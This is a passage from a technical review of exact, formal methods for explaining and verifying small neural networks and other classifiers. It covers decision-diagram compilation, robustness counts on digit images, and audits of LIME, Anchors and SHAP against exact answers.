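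Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same sampled inputs. They ranked SHAP's features by the size of their scores and measured agreement on the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the iris flower dataset. They see essentially no correlation between the two tools. The comparison suggests that the definitions often disagree on ordinary models too, but the number of features strongly affects the agreement score. The iris data have only four features, so every top-five list contains all of them. The digit images have 784 pixels, so two methods could easily pick different sets of five without disagreeing much about the image.

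## Case studies of networks compiled into decision diagrams

Compiling a network into a decision diagram takes a lot of computation, but computing exact answers from the diagram takes little. Researchers have compiled only small networks, mostly trained on handwritten digits. The case studies therefore show what can be learned from exact answers, but provide little evidence about the networks that companies deploy. Running the network on samples could also have produced some of their findings, with much less computation.

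### A network that tells 0 from 1

Shi and colleagues trained a network to tell 0 from 1 in scanned digits of 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. It reached an accuracy of 98.74%, and they compiled it into an SDD of 5,900 nodes. The diagram gives the network's answer for all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible images.

Tang and colleagues used a similar design on the same kind of images and describe it in more detail. Two convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and a last layer combines the results. The filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer and 2 by 2 outputs of that layer in the second, and both move two positions at a time. Tang and colleagues train each neuron with a smooth function, then replace it with a step function so that the output is 0 or 1. This lowered their network's accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%. Any proof applies only to the network with the step functions.

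The small filters probably made it possible to compile a network with 256 inputs. Each neuron in the first layer depends on nine pixels, so its diagram needs at most a few dozen nodes. If the network doesn't pad the image, filters of these sizes never reach the last three rows and columns, so only 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the output.

#### Three pixels that settle the answer

For one image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found an abductive explanation of only three pixels. As long as these keep their values, the network outputs "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. The explanation therefore covers 2^253 images, an eighth of the input space.

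Sampling could have suggested this rule but not proved it. Someone who suspected these three pixels mattered could fix them, fill in the rest at random 3,000 times, and get "0" every time. They could then be 95% confident that the rule fails for fewer than one in a thousand such images. Finding the pixels is harder, because an image has about 2.8 million sets of three. A search that adds one pixel at a time, as Anchors does, looks at far fewer sets but may miss the right one.

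Shi and colleagues used such explanations to build images that fool the network. They kept the pixels in the explanation and drew something else with the rest. The network is so accurate that real 1s must rarely contain the three-pixel pattern, so a test set does little to reveal this weakness.

One can find fooling images without a diagram, though, by changing pixels in a real image and querying the network until its answer changes. A single query confirms the result. The explanation adds a guarantee that the recipe works for every drawing, which would be useful to an attacker who has a copy of the network's weights but can't query the deployed network.

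#### Pixels that the network ignores

The compiled diagram also revealed interior pixels that never affect the output, even though the network's structure connects them to it. The filter sizes show which border pixels are unconnected, but not which interior pixels have no effect, because that depends on what the network learned.

A sampler could flip such a pixel in a million random images and find no change. That is probably enough evidence for a pixel in a digit, but it may not be for a feature such as an applicant's sex, if a regulator requires proof that the feature never changes a decision.

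### Similar accuracy, different robustness

In their best-known result, Shi and colleagues compared two networks trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. Robustness here is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes a network's answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 flips | 3.62 flips |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 flips | 2.61 flips |

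The networks' accuracies differ by little more than a percentage point, but network 1 is more than three times as robust over all possible images. Nearly all of those images look like static. On test images, which are the ones a user would care about, network 1 is only 1.7 times as robust, and an attacker needs to change fewer than five of an image's 256 pixels on average to change its classification.

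Network 1's average robustness of 11.77 flips is possible only if it gives the same answer to at least nine tenths of all 256-pixel images. This follows from Harper's theorem, which describes how quickly sets of bit strings grow when one adds their neighbours. By the same theorem, a function that gives each answer to half of the images can have an average robustness of at most about 6.9 flips, which a majority vote among the pixels achieves. Much of the network's apparent robustness therefore comes from putting nearly all images, most of which look like static, in one class. A hundred queries with random images would have shown this imbalance.

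Estimating robustness from queries is harder. It is easy to show that an image is not robust by finding flips that change the answer. Showing that no four flips change it takes about 178 million queries for a single image, and more than 6 × 10^18 for 11 flips. A clever attack usually needs far fewer queries, but it gives only an upper bound on the robustness.

Sampling images works well for estimating average robustness if an exact method computes the robustness of each sampled image. If robustness has a standard deviation of five flips across images, a sample of 2,500 gives a standard error of 0.1 flips. The test-set averages in the table are estimates of this type.

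Comparing two networks shows that networks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness, but not how often they do. Tang and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design to tell 0 from 1 and measured their robustness on sample images rather than static. Average robustness ranged from 1.83 to 7.87 flips, which is better evidence that it varies widely between similar networks. However, they give the accuracy of only one network, so their results don't show whether the more robust networks were more or less accurate.

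Robustness on individual images can be measured without a complete diagram of the network. For each image, a SAT solver checked whether flipping one pixel could change the network's answer, then two, and so on until it found a change. This took between 53 minutes and two hours per network, and the most robust network took longest. Someone who only wants to compare robustness on realistic images can therefore skip the final step of compilation.

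### Compiling the neighbourhood of an image

Zhang and colleagues tested their tool, BDD4BNN, on 12 networks trained to recognise all ten digits. The networks have weights of +1 or −1 and take black-and-white images of 9 to 784 pixels. The largest has four internal blocks with 200 hidden neurons in total. Each compilation ran on one processor core with an eight-hour limit.

For the whole input space, the tool worked only on very small networks.

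| Pixels | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | Almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 0.78 seconds |
| 16 | 96 | 25.14% | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 25 | 27.12% | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | Not finished in 8 hours |

Random guessing gives about 10% accuracy, so none of the four fully compiled networks is much use as a classifier. A proof about all inputs to such a network has little practical value beyond showing that the method works.

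They therefore usually limited the inputs to a region around one image. For eight networks with inputs of 64 to 784 pixels, they picked ten images, one of each digit, and compiled the region within a given number of pixel flips of each image.

| Flips allowed | Images in the region (100 pixels) | Images in the region (784 pixels) | Compilations finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 307,721 | 80 of 80 |
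| 3 | 166,751 | 80 million | 80 of 80 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 15.7 billion | 80 of 80 |
| 5 | 79 million | 2.5 trillion | 75 of 80 |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 319 trillion | 48 of 80 |

Many of these regions are small enough that a program can test every image in them. One of the networks with 100 pixels has 150 hidden neurons and needs about 15,500 additions per image. At a billion additions per second, a simple program would test all 4.1 million images within four flips in about a minute, while the tool took 24 minutes on average. Testing every image is just as exact, so compilation has no advantage here for counting errors alone.

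For some larger images, compiling is far faster than running the network on every image in a region. For the most accurate network, which takes 784-pixel images and classifies 88.23% of test images correctly, the tool took 6.6 seconds on average to compile a region of 15.7 billion images. It took about four minutes for regions of 319 trillion images, which is too many for any program to run through the network in a reasonable time.

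Networks with more pixels were easier to compile. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons per layer matters most, and this network has only 30 in its first layer. Another likely reason is that a few flips hardly affect a neuron with many inputs. If each input were independently and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the weighted sum of 784 inputs would typically be about 28 away from its average, compared with 10 for 100 inputs. Six flips can change the sum by at most 12. Many neurons in the larger network therefore can't change their output anywhere in the region, and the program can treat them as constants.

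### What the compiled regions revealed

For eight of the ten images, flipping up to six pixels never changes the most accurate network's answer. The network misclassifies the unaltered image of a 5, and flipping a single pixel can change its answer for the image of a 1.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a different kind of region, in which the 28 pixels of the top row can take any values and the rest of the image stays fixed. Each of the ten images, including the eight that had withstood six flips, had a version in this region that the network misclassified. This is consistent with the earlier result because changing the top row can flip up to 28 pixels, but it shows that robustness to six flips does not guarantee robustness to small marks at the edge.

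Some of these errors are very rare. For the image of a 7, only 110 of the 268,435,456 possible top rows lead to a wrong answer, and the tool counted them in less than a minute. A million random top rows would have about a 66% chance of missing all 110, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 7.3 million. In another network, 18 of the 166,751 images within three pixel flips of a 0 are misclassified. A thousand random images would miss all 18 about 90% of the time, but testing the whole region would be easy.

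An error rate of one in 2.4 million would hardly be noticeable if random dirt on a scanner changed the top row. But an attacker could use the compiled diagram to list all 110 top-row patterns that cause an error.

The error counts include cases where the network had already misclassified the original image. One network with 100-pixel inputs misclassified about 45% of the images within two pixel flips of an original, averaged over ten originals. It misclassified six of those ten, and the regions around the six contain 92% of the errors. Most of the 45% therefore reflects the network's poor accuracy rather than sensitivity to small changes.

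Zhang and colleagues also used the diagrams to compute abductive explanations for why the network mistakes versions of a 1 for a 2 or a 5 when only the top row varies. These explanations are much weaker than the three-pixel explanation for a 0, because the other 756 pixels are held fixed.

They also computed "essential features", the pixel values shared by every image in a region that the network puts in a certain class. These features are necessary for the class, whereas an abductive explanation is sufficient for it. One could estimate them by listing the pixels that never vary in a sample of misclassified images. The list would include every essential pixel, but might also include others that happen not to vary in that sample.

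### Faster than an approximate counter

Zhang and colleagues compared their tool with NPAQ, the approximate counter for BNNs described earlier, on 120 cases covering four networks, ten images and regions of two to four flips. Their tool finished every case, while NPAQ ran out of time on five. On the other 115, their tool was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ on average, depending on the network and the region.

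The largest speedup is for regions of 5,051 images, where the tool took 0.14 seconds and NPAQ about three minutes. Listing all 5,051 images would also take a fraction of a second, so this result reflects NPAQ's overhead more than the value of compilation. On another network with 100 pixels, the speedup fell from 416 times at two pixel flips to 40 at three and 5 at four. Diagrams grow quickly with the region, so NPAQ might be faster in larger regions, but the comparison stops at four flips.

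On the network with 784 pixels, the tool was 693 to 1,250 times as fast, which is more impressive because the regions are too large to list. But at three and four flips, NPAQ finished only for images with no errors in the region, so these cases don't test how well it counts errors.

NPAQ was set to give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. Comparison with the exact counts showed that 89 of its 115 estimates, or 77%, were within that factor. This is three fewer than 80% would require, a shortfall that could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that the guarantee fails. The other 26 estimates were off by more than a factor of 1.8, which shows that such estimates can be quite far off in practice.

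One figure in the comparison appears to be wrong. For the network with 150 hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that 97% of the images within four flips are misclassified on average, three times NPAQ's estimate. But their own results on safe distances imply a share of 3% or less for four of the ten images, so the average can't be that high. The error doesn't affect the running times, but it makes NPAQ look less accurate on this network than it probably is.

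### Learning a diagram from queries

An earlier method by Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) builds a diagram largely by querying the network. The program proposes a diagram, and a SAT solver checks whether it agrees with the network on every input in the region. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input on which they differ, and the program uses further queries to correct the diagram. The final diagram is exact because the solver has confirmed that it matches the network throughout the region.

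According to Zhang and colleagues, the method needs n solver calls and about 6n² + n log m queries to the network to build a diagram with n nodes over m variables. A diagram of 10,000 nodes therefore needs about 600 million queries. For a region of six flips, the method took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes. Zhang and colleagues' own tool took about three seconds for a region of the same size on a network with ten hidden neurons and ten classes.

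The two networks differ, so the ratio of more than 100 to 1 is only a rough guide. But the larger network compiled faster, so translating the neurons directly is probably much better. The learning method uses trial and error to recover information that can be read from the weights.

### How compilation time grows

In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (January 2026), Brassart and Simon compiled networks with one hidden layer for the whole input space, keeping real-valued weights. The table shows the average time for networks with ten hidden neurons and different numbers of inputs, and for networks with 15 inputs and different numbers of hidden neurons.

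| Number varied | Time when it is the number of inputs | Time when it is the number of hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 seconds | 0.80 seconds |
| 10 | 0.18 seconds | 3.39 seconds |
| 15 | 3.54 seconds | 18.4 seconds |
| 20 | 102.5 seconds | 115.3 seconds |
| 25 | 2,693 seconds | 956.8 seconds |

Going from 20 to 25 inputs multiplied the compilation time by 26, so each extra input nearly doubled it. If this continued, 30 inputs would take about 20 hours and 35 inputs about three weeks. At that rate, compilation time grows almost as fast as the truth table, which doubles with each input. At 25 inputs, a truth table has about 34 million rows and fits in four megabytes. A simple program could fill it in within seconds, while compiling the diagram took 45 minutes.

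The diagram is still useful because it can answer some questions without going through every row. But for a network this small, the truth table is enough to count inputs or find irrelevant ones. Compilation becomes worthwhile when the table is too large to build and the diagram is still small, as in the digit network with 5,900 nodes. In these experiments, time ran out before the networks reached that point.

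Twenty-five inputs represent fewer than 25 features when a feature such as age needs several yes-or-no inputs. When Brassart and Simon converted four common datasets, seven features about Titanic passengers became 16 inputs, eight medical features about diabetes became 29, and 14 census features for predicting income became 113. Because of these limits, they compiled only small helper networks that work alongside a larger one.

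### Why the limits differ so much

The largest compiled networks have 25, 36, 256 or 784 inputs, depending on the study. These numbers are hard to compare because the studies differ in the inputs they cover, the network's structure and weights, and the construction.

| Study | Weights | Inputs to each first-layer neuron | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Real | A small patch of pixels | All 2^256 | SDD of 5,900 nodes |
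| Brassart and Simon | Real | All 25 | All 2^25 | 45 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | +1 or −1 | All 36 | All 2^36 | 3 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | +1 or −1 | All 784 | Within six flips of an image | 4 minutes on the most accurate network |

The tool handled networks with up to 784 inputs only on small regions of the input space. Even a region of 319 trillion images is a tiny fraction of the 10^236 possible images. The tool could not handle a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons over the whole input space.

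That network failed even though the diagrams for its individual neurons are small. A neuron that counts 64 literals needs at most 1,056 nodes. The difficulty is tracking all ten neurons at once. After a diagram has tested 32 of the 64 pixels, it can merge two settings of those pixels only if the remaining pixels affect the output in the same way for both. For a single neuron, this happens whenever both settings satisfy the same number of literals, so there are at most 33 cases. For ten neurons, all ten counts generally have to match, and there are up to 33^10 combinations, or about 10^15. The 32 pixels have only 4.3 billion settings, so the diagram may be able to merge few of them. This also explains why Brassart and Simon's compilation times rose so steeply with the number of hidden neurons.

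Small filters avoid much of this problem. Once a diagram has tested the nine pixels under a filter, that neuron's output is fixed, and the diagram needs to keep only one bit instead of a running sum. With a good variable order, the diagram therefore has to track only a few unfinished neurons at a time. An SDD can also group the variables by patch, which an OBDD can't do. So the structure of the connections can matter more than the number of inputs.

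The software also differs. Brassart and Simon build an OBDD for each neuron, then substitute these diagrams into those for the next layer. Zhang and colleagues use the construction described earlier and an established decision-diagram library. Nobody has run both programs on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the weights and how much from the programs.

### What the precision of the weights does

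Restricting weights to +1 and −1 reduces diagram size most when a neuron has many inputs. For a filter with nine inputs, the restriction limits the diagram to 25 nodes, but the general bound for real weights is also only in the tens. The digit network could therefore keep real weights without making its filters' diagrams much larger.

Rounding real weights to a few digits seems a good compromise, since whole-number weights have a much better bound for neurons with many inputs. Tang and colleagues tried this rounding on their ten digit networks. They scaled each neuron's weights so that the largest number had the chosen size, then dropped the remaining decimals.

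| Construction | Gates in the network's circuit |
|---|---|
| Real weights, Tang and colleagues' method | 1,595–4,963 |
| Real weights, Shi and colleagues' method | 3,994–6,049 |
| Whole numbers up to 100 | 37,474–51,952 |
| Whole numbers up to 1,000 | 53,971–57,511 |
| Whole numbers up to 10,000 | 54,883–57,511 |

The rounded networks had much larger circuits, and checking their robustness took more than ten hours. The bound for whole-number weights explains why rounding didn't help. For nine weights of up to 100, it can exceed 8,000 nodes, far above the general bound for nine inputs. Rounding can only help when a neuron has so many inputs that the general bound becomes impractically large.

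The circuits also stopped growing, and with whole numbers up to 10,000, seven of the ten had exactly 57,511 gates. This is probably the maximum for this design under the construction, reached when almost every setting of a filter's inputs leaves a different threshold. Many of those thresholds must lead to the same outputs, or the circuits for real weights couldn't be so small, but the whole-number construction apparently gives them separate nodes. The tenfold difference is therefore partly due to the construction, and merging equivalent nodes would probably remove much of it.

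Rounding a network's weights also changes the network being verified. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied networks with 4- to 10-bit weights, using an integer programming solver instead of diagrams. They point out that rounding can make a robust network lose its robustness or a non-robust one become robust. In their experiments, accuracy stayed similar at different precisions, but robustness improved greatly with more bits when the training took the rounding into account. So even if the original and rounded networks get the same test images right, a proof about one may not hold for the other.

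## Controlled tests of explainers against exact answers

An exact method can check another tool's explanation by searching for an input that contradicts it or by counting how many inputs do. It can also compute the score that a tool such as SHAP only estimates. Researchers have run such tests mostly on small classifiers for tables of personal data. LIME and Anchors do badly in these tests, but how badly depends on which inputs the exact method considers.

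### Checking the precision of anchors by counting

In 2019, Narodytska and colleagues trained binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, on three datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues had used to test Anchors. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (the "adult" dataset), how a loan application turns out ("lending") and whether a released prisoner is rearrested ("recidivism"). Each network has three internal blocks, with about 25 neurons per layer. Their accuracies were 82%, 83% and 63%, respectively.

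For each dataset, they ran Anchors on 300 random test inputs with its usual precision target of 95%. On average, Anchors reported a precision above 99%. They then used an approximate model counter to estimate how many inputs match each rule and how many of those get the same output as the explained input. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rule's precision when all matching inputs are equally likely.

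| Dataset | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, inputs near the explained one |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

With a gap of 0.34, the counted precision for the adult data is about 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing randomly between the two classes.

The counter's formal guarantee is too weak to confirm these gaps. It allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of two counts may be off by a factor of 3.24, and a measured precision of 0.65 could in principle reflect a true precision of 0.99. In practice the counter is much more accurate. Narodytska and colleagues cite an observed error of about 3.7% and saw similar accuracy in their own trials. Errors of that size in both counts would move a precision of 0.65 by less than 0.05, so the gaps are almost certainly real, though not formally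 proven.

### Looking for a single counterexample

A stricter test uses a solver to check whether any input at all matches an explanation but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied this test to LIME and Anchors on five datasets in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. Their models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, rather than neural networks. They explained the prediction for every distinct row, between 778 and 5,579 per dataset.

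| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average features in an anchor | Average features in a minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit risk) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

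The anchors' lengths explain much of this. On the German data, the smallest sufficient set the solver found for any applicant had three features, while the average anchor had 2.2, so most anchors were probably too short to be sufficient. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, so a short rule can be sufficient. That may also be why the lending data had the smallest gap in the counting study.

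Some counterexamples were real cases. In a small dataset of animals, Anchors gave a rule about hair, milk, teeth and fins to explain why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. The rule also applied to a toad in the same dataset, but the model classified the toad as an amphibian.

But the test is much stricter than Anchors' own target of 95% precision. A rule that leaves ten features free, each with five possible values, applies to about 9.8 million inputs. With a single exception, the rule fails the test, even though its precision would be 0.9999999. A failure rate of 80% or 99% therefore doesn't show that Anchors missed that target. Marques-Silva defends the strict test by citing the original definition of an anchor, under which changes to the other feature values "do not matter". Most of these anchors will mislead anyone who takes that definition literally.

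The test suits LIME even less, because LIME's top features aren't meant to be sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues also set the number of features LIME returned to the size of a minimal explanation they had already computed, which makes it hard to compare LIME's figures with those for Anchors.

They also used the solver to repair the anchors that failed. The program frees features one at a time, as for any abductive explanation, but leaves those in the anchor until last, so the proven explanation tends to keep much of the original rule. For models of this size, repair is usually fast. On four of the datasets it took less than half a second on average, about as long as Anchors or LIME took to produce an explanation. On the German data it took about 8 seconds, and finding a smallest explanation took 63 seconds.

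### Do both methods consider the same inputs?

The main objection to these studies is that the exact methods and Anchors weight inputs differently. The counter gives every combination of feature values the same weight. Anchors copies the values of the free features from rows of a dataset, so common combinations count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues defined precision relative to a "distribution of interest" as early as 2016, so an anchor's precision depends on the distribution used, and the two methods need not find the same value.

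For the three-input neuron, the rule "A = 1" has a precision of 0.75 when all inputs count equally. If B is a coin flip in the real data and C is 1 in only 2% of cases, the rule's precision on data-like inputs is 0.99. Neither method has made an error, but the 0.24 gap is close to the one for recidivism.

In the adult data, the equal weighting also includes impossible people, such as husbands who have never married. A network's output for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

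Results on real people suggest that the distribution accounts for most of the gap. Ribeiro and colleagues tested held-out people from the same three datasets and found that average precision never fell below 93%, compared with roughly 65% to 86% in the counts. They used different classifiers, so the comparison is indirect, but the choice of classifier alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

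Narodytska and colleagues partly addressed the objection by counting only inputs near the explained one, where they expected Anchors to do better. They included an input if it matched the rule and differed from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features. The gap for the adult data fell from 0.34 to 0.20, which confirms that the choice of inputs matters, but the gap for recidivism hardly changed.

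Most inputs in this neighbourhood can still be far from the explained one. If a rule leaves ten features free and each has five possible values, about 81% of the inputs differ from the explained input in exactly five features, the most allowed. The count still weights all inputs equally and includes impossible ones, such as unmarried husbands. So the remaining gaps of 0.08 to 0.21 can't show that Anchors estimates precision badly on the distribution it samples from.

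### Ruling out impossible combinations

A better response to the objection is to tell the solver which combinations can't occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extracted rules such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married" from the training data. They kept only the rules that held for every training row, which left about 2,000 rules per dataset. They then checked explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors against all inputs, and again against only the inputs that obey the rules. The tests covered 62 versions of 24 datasets, and the models included binarized networks with up to 122 neurons.

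| Explainer | Binarized networks, all inputs | Binarized networks, with rules | Boosted trees, all inputs | Boosted trees, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Anchors | 6.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

The figures are the average shares of explanations that passed the strict test. For the binarized networks, the share for Anchors rose by more than 63 percentage points, which means that for nearly two thirds of the anchors, every counterexample violated a rule that holds throughout the training set. This is the best evidence that the earlier results understated how well Anchors performs on realistic inputs.

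About 30% of the anchors still had a counterexample that satisfied all the rules. Such inputs may be very rare, so these anchors may still meet their 95% target. The rules probably also exclude many real inputs, because each rule failed for about 1% of test rows on average and each dataset had some 2,000 rules. The solver does not check those inputs for counterexamples, so the true share of anchors without a counterexample may be lower than 70.1%.

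SHAP's 95% needs more caution because a long list of features passes the test easily, and a list of all features always passes. Yu and colleagues turned SHAP's scores into a list by taking every feature whose score supported the decision. They found that most of the correct explanations from all three tools were much longer than necessary. SHAP's lead over Anchors is therefore not evidence that SHAP is better at finding the features that determine a decision.

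The rules also shortened the exact method's explanations. For binarized networks on the adult data, the smallest abductive explanations shrank from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average, and on the recidivism data from 7.0 to 4.0. Given the rule that husbands are married, for example, an explanation that fixes the relationship as husband no longer has to fix the marital status as well. However, the guarantee then holds only for inputs that obey the rules. Yu and colleagues can list the rules that an explanation relies on, so a user can check whether they are believable.

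Marques-Silva acknowledges the objection that some inputs are impossible, and he notes that results improve with background knowledge. He still concludes that explainers such as Anchors are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, and cites the counts by Narodytska and colleagues as indirect confirmation. But those counts weight all combinations equally, so the same objection applies to them and they add little support.

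### Running times

The exact method was also much faster on the binarized networks.

| Method | Binarized networks | Boosted trees | Decision lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | 0.196 s | 0.080 s | 0.002 s |
| Abductive explanation, with rules | 0.152 s | 0.082 s | 0.001 s |
| LIME | 15.6 s | 0.098 s | 3.8 s |
| SHAP | 183 s | 0.006 s | 42.6 s |
| Anchors | 11.4 s | 0.351 s | 3.8 s |

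These times reflect the software more than the methods. A computer can evaluate a decision list, a short chain of if-then rules, almost instantly, yet LIME took nearly four seconds to explain one. Most of that time must have been overhead from querying the model, and the same is probably true of the small networks. On boosted trees, which have fast software, SHAP took 6 milliseconds and was more than ten times as fast as the exact method.

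The table shows that proven explanations are practical for networks with about a hundred neurons and tabular inputs, but not whether they are practical for larger networks.

### A test that holds the distribution fixed

A test of whether Anchors estimates precision accurately must use the same network, rule and input distribution for the estimate and the exact answer. For tabular data, the exact answer can be computed without a solver. Anchors takes the free features from the rows of a finite dataset, so one can fix the rule's features, fill in the rest from each row in turn and run the network each time. With 5,000 rows, 5,000 runs give the rule's exact precision under the distribution Anchors uses. The estimation error is the difference between this exact value and the precision Anchors reports. If the exact value differs from the counter's result, that difference comes from the input distribution,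 apart from the counter's small error.

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) defines a version of the strict test in which an explanation has to hold only for the rows of a dataset. This is an ordinary abductive explanation under the constraint that no other inputs can occur. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient in this sense takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. A fair comparison could therefore keep the exact definition and apply it to a set of inputs that both sides accept.

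The closest published test used decision trees, for which precision is easier to compute. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors first on the original training data and then on data drawn uniformly from all inputs, so that Anchors would not be at a disadvantage. In both settings, the explanations from Anchors were neither precise nor short. They often included features that the tree never tests for the input being explained.

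With uniform data, a mismatch in distribution should no longer explain the failures, so some of the error seems to come from Anchors itself. However, according to the same paper, the software can generate samples that don't follow the distribution of the data it receives. No comparable test on neural networks appears to have been published. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a related result for naive Bayes classifiers, where Anchors and SHAP were slower than an exact method and chose features that did not correlate strongly with those common in abductive explanations.

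*A Sea of Words* (2022) reports an error in Anchors for text that doesn't depend on the distribution. It proves that a version of Anchors that examines every candidate rule never includes a word that the model ignores. The standard software, which doesn't examine every rule, put the word "indie" in four anchors in one experiment although the model ignored that word. An ignored word doesn't affect precision under any distribution, so the likely cause is the incomplete search. Such cases were uncommon, but a reader can't recognise them from the explanation.

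### Newer audits

The figures from 2019 and 2022 describe the software of that time and very small models. Two audits from 2025 used different checks.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looked for anchors that contradict each other. If one anchor predicts rearrest, another predicts no rearrest and some input matches both, then at least one of them is wrong about that input. Someone without access to the model could run this check, because it needs only the anchors. The study found 150 such conflicts among 341 anchors for a neural network trained on the recidivism data, and 87 among 333 for boosted trees trained on the same data. It found conflicts on every dataset and with every type of model it tested.

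Each conflict proves that at least one of the two anchors is not strictly sufficient. However, the shared input may be an unrealistic combination, like the solver's counterexamples, and both rules may still have a precision above 95%. Conflicts are also rare as a share of the roughly 58,000 pairs that the 341 anchors form. Conflicts matter most when two people compare their explanations and find that both rules apply to both of them.

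*Extending XReason* (2025) compared how SHAP, LIME and a formal explainer ranked the features of network traffic in an intrusion-detection dataset. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the average correlation with the formal ranking was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. LIME's correlation on single inputs ranged from −0.70 to 0.72. The paper concludes that its formal method is more correct, but SHAP and the formal method use different definitions, so low agreement is expected even if both computed their answers perfectly. SHAP gave identical results when run twice, so random variation doesn't explain its disagreement with the formal ranking.

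### Computing exact SHAP scores

A fairer test of SHAP compares its estimates with exact scores under the same definition. Until recently, this was possible only for networks with few features. In May 2026, Boetius and colleagues published Verified SHAP, described earlier, which adds up weighted bounds for groups of feature sets and splits the groups until the total is precise enough.

The neuron at A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 is a small example. To score A, the program uses the four subsets of {B, C}. When all inputs are equally likely, fixing A adds 1/4 to the expected output, unless B and C are both already fixed, in which case it adds nothing. The table assumes the bounds within each group are as tight as possible.

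| Groups of sets | Lower bound on A's score | Upper bound on A's score |
|---|---|---|
| All four sets together | 0 | 1/4 |
| Sets without B; sets with B | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Sets without B; B alone; B and C | 1/6 | 1/6 |

After the first split, both sets without B add exactly 1/4, so the program doesn't need to split that group again. After the second split, the bounds meet at the exact score of 1/6. Using three groups for four sets saves little, but in a larger network a single group can contain billions of sets.

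To bound a whole group at once, the program gives each feature a variable between 0 (the background value) and 1 (the explained value). Splitting on a feature fixes its variable at 0 or 1. Bound propagation then bounds the network's output over all values of the remaining variables. These include intermediate values that correspond to no feature set, but on three datasets they made the bounds only slightly looser. The bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop early and still have a proven range for each score.

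#### What the program could compute

Boetius and colleagues used the program to explain a handwritten digit. They divided the image into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and treated each patch as a feature, which gives 2^64 sets of features, or more than 10^19. The program computed all 64 exact scores in 34 seconds, after splitting at most about two million groups. The bounds already showed a clear pattern after 25 seconds.

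The search was probably much easier than a search over 2^64 sets would usually be. "Removing" a patch meant setting its pixels to zero, which normally means black, so removing a patch that was already black changed nothing, and much of a digit image is black. This fits Boetius and colleagues' explanation that the program was fast because it detected that the output was the same for very many sets. A result on one image with this baseline therefore doesn't show that the method can handle any network with 64 features.

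The results for tabular data are more representative. The program explained ten test inputs per dataset, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit on one graphics processor. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means each score is known to plus or minus 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Enumerating all sets | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
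| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | Out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | Out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | Not finished |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not finished |
| Annealing | 38 | Out of memory | 269 s | Not finished | Not finished |
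| Sonar | 60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not finished | Not finished |

Exact scores were possible for up to 25 features, which form about 34 million sets. The older program, which enumerates every set, was faster until it ran out of memory. For the Auto network, which has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, evaluating every set on every background row takes about six trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. A program that processed the sets in batches and kept only running totals could probably match or beat Verified SHAP at this size. For Sonar, the same calculation would take centuries, so Verified SHAP has a real advantage there.

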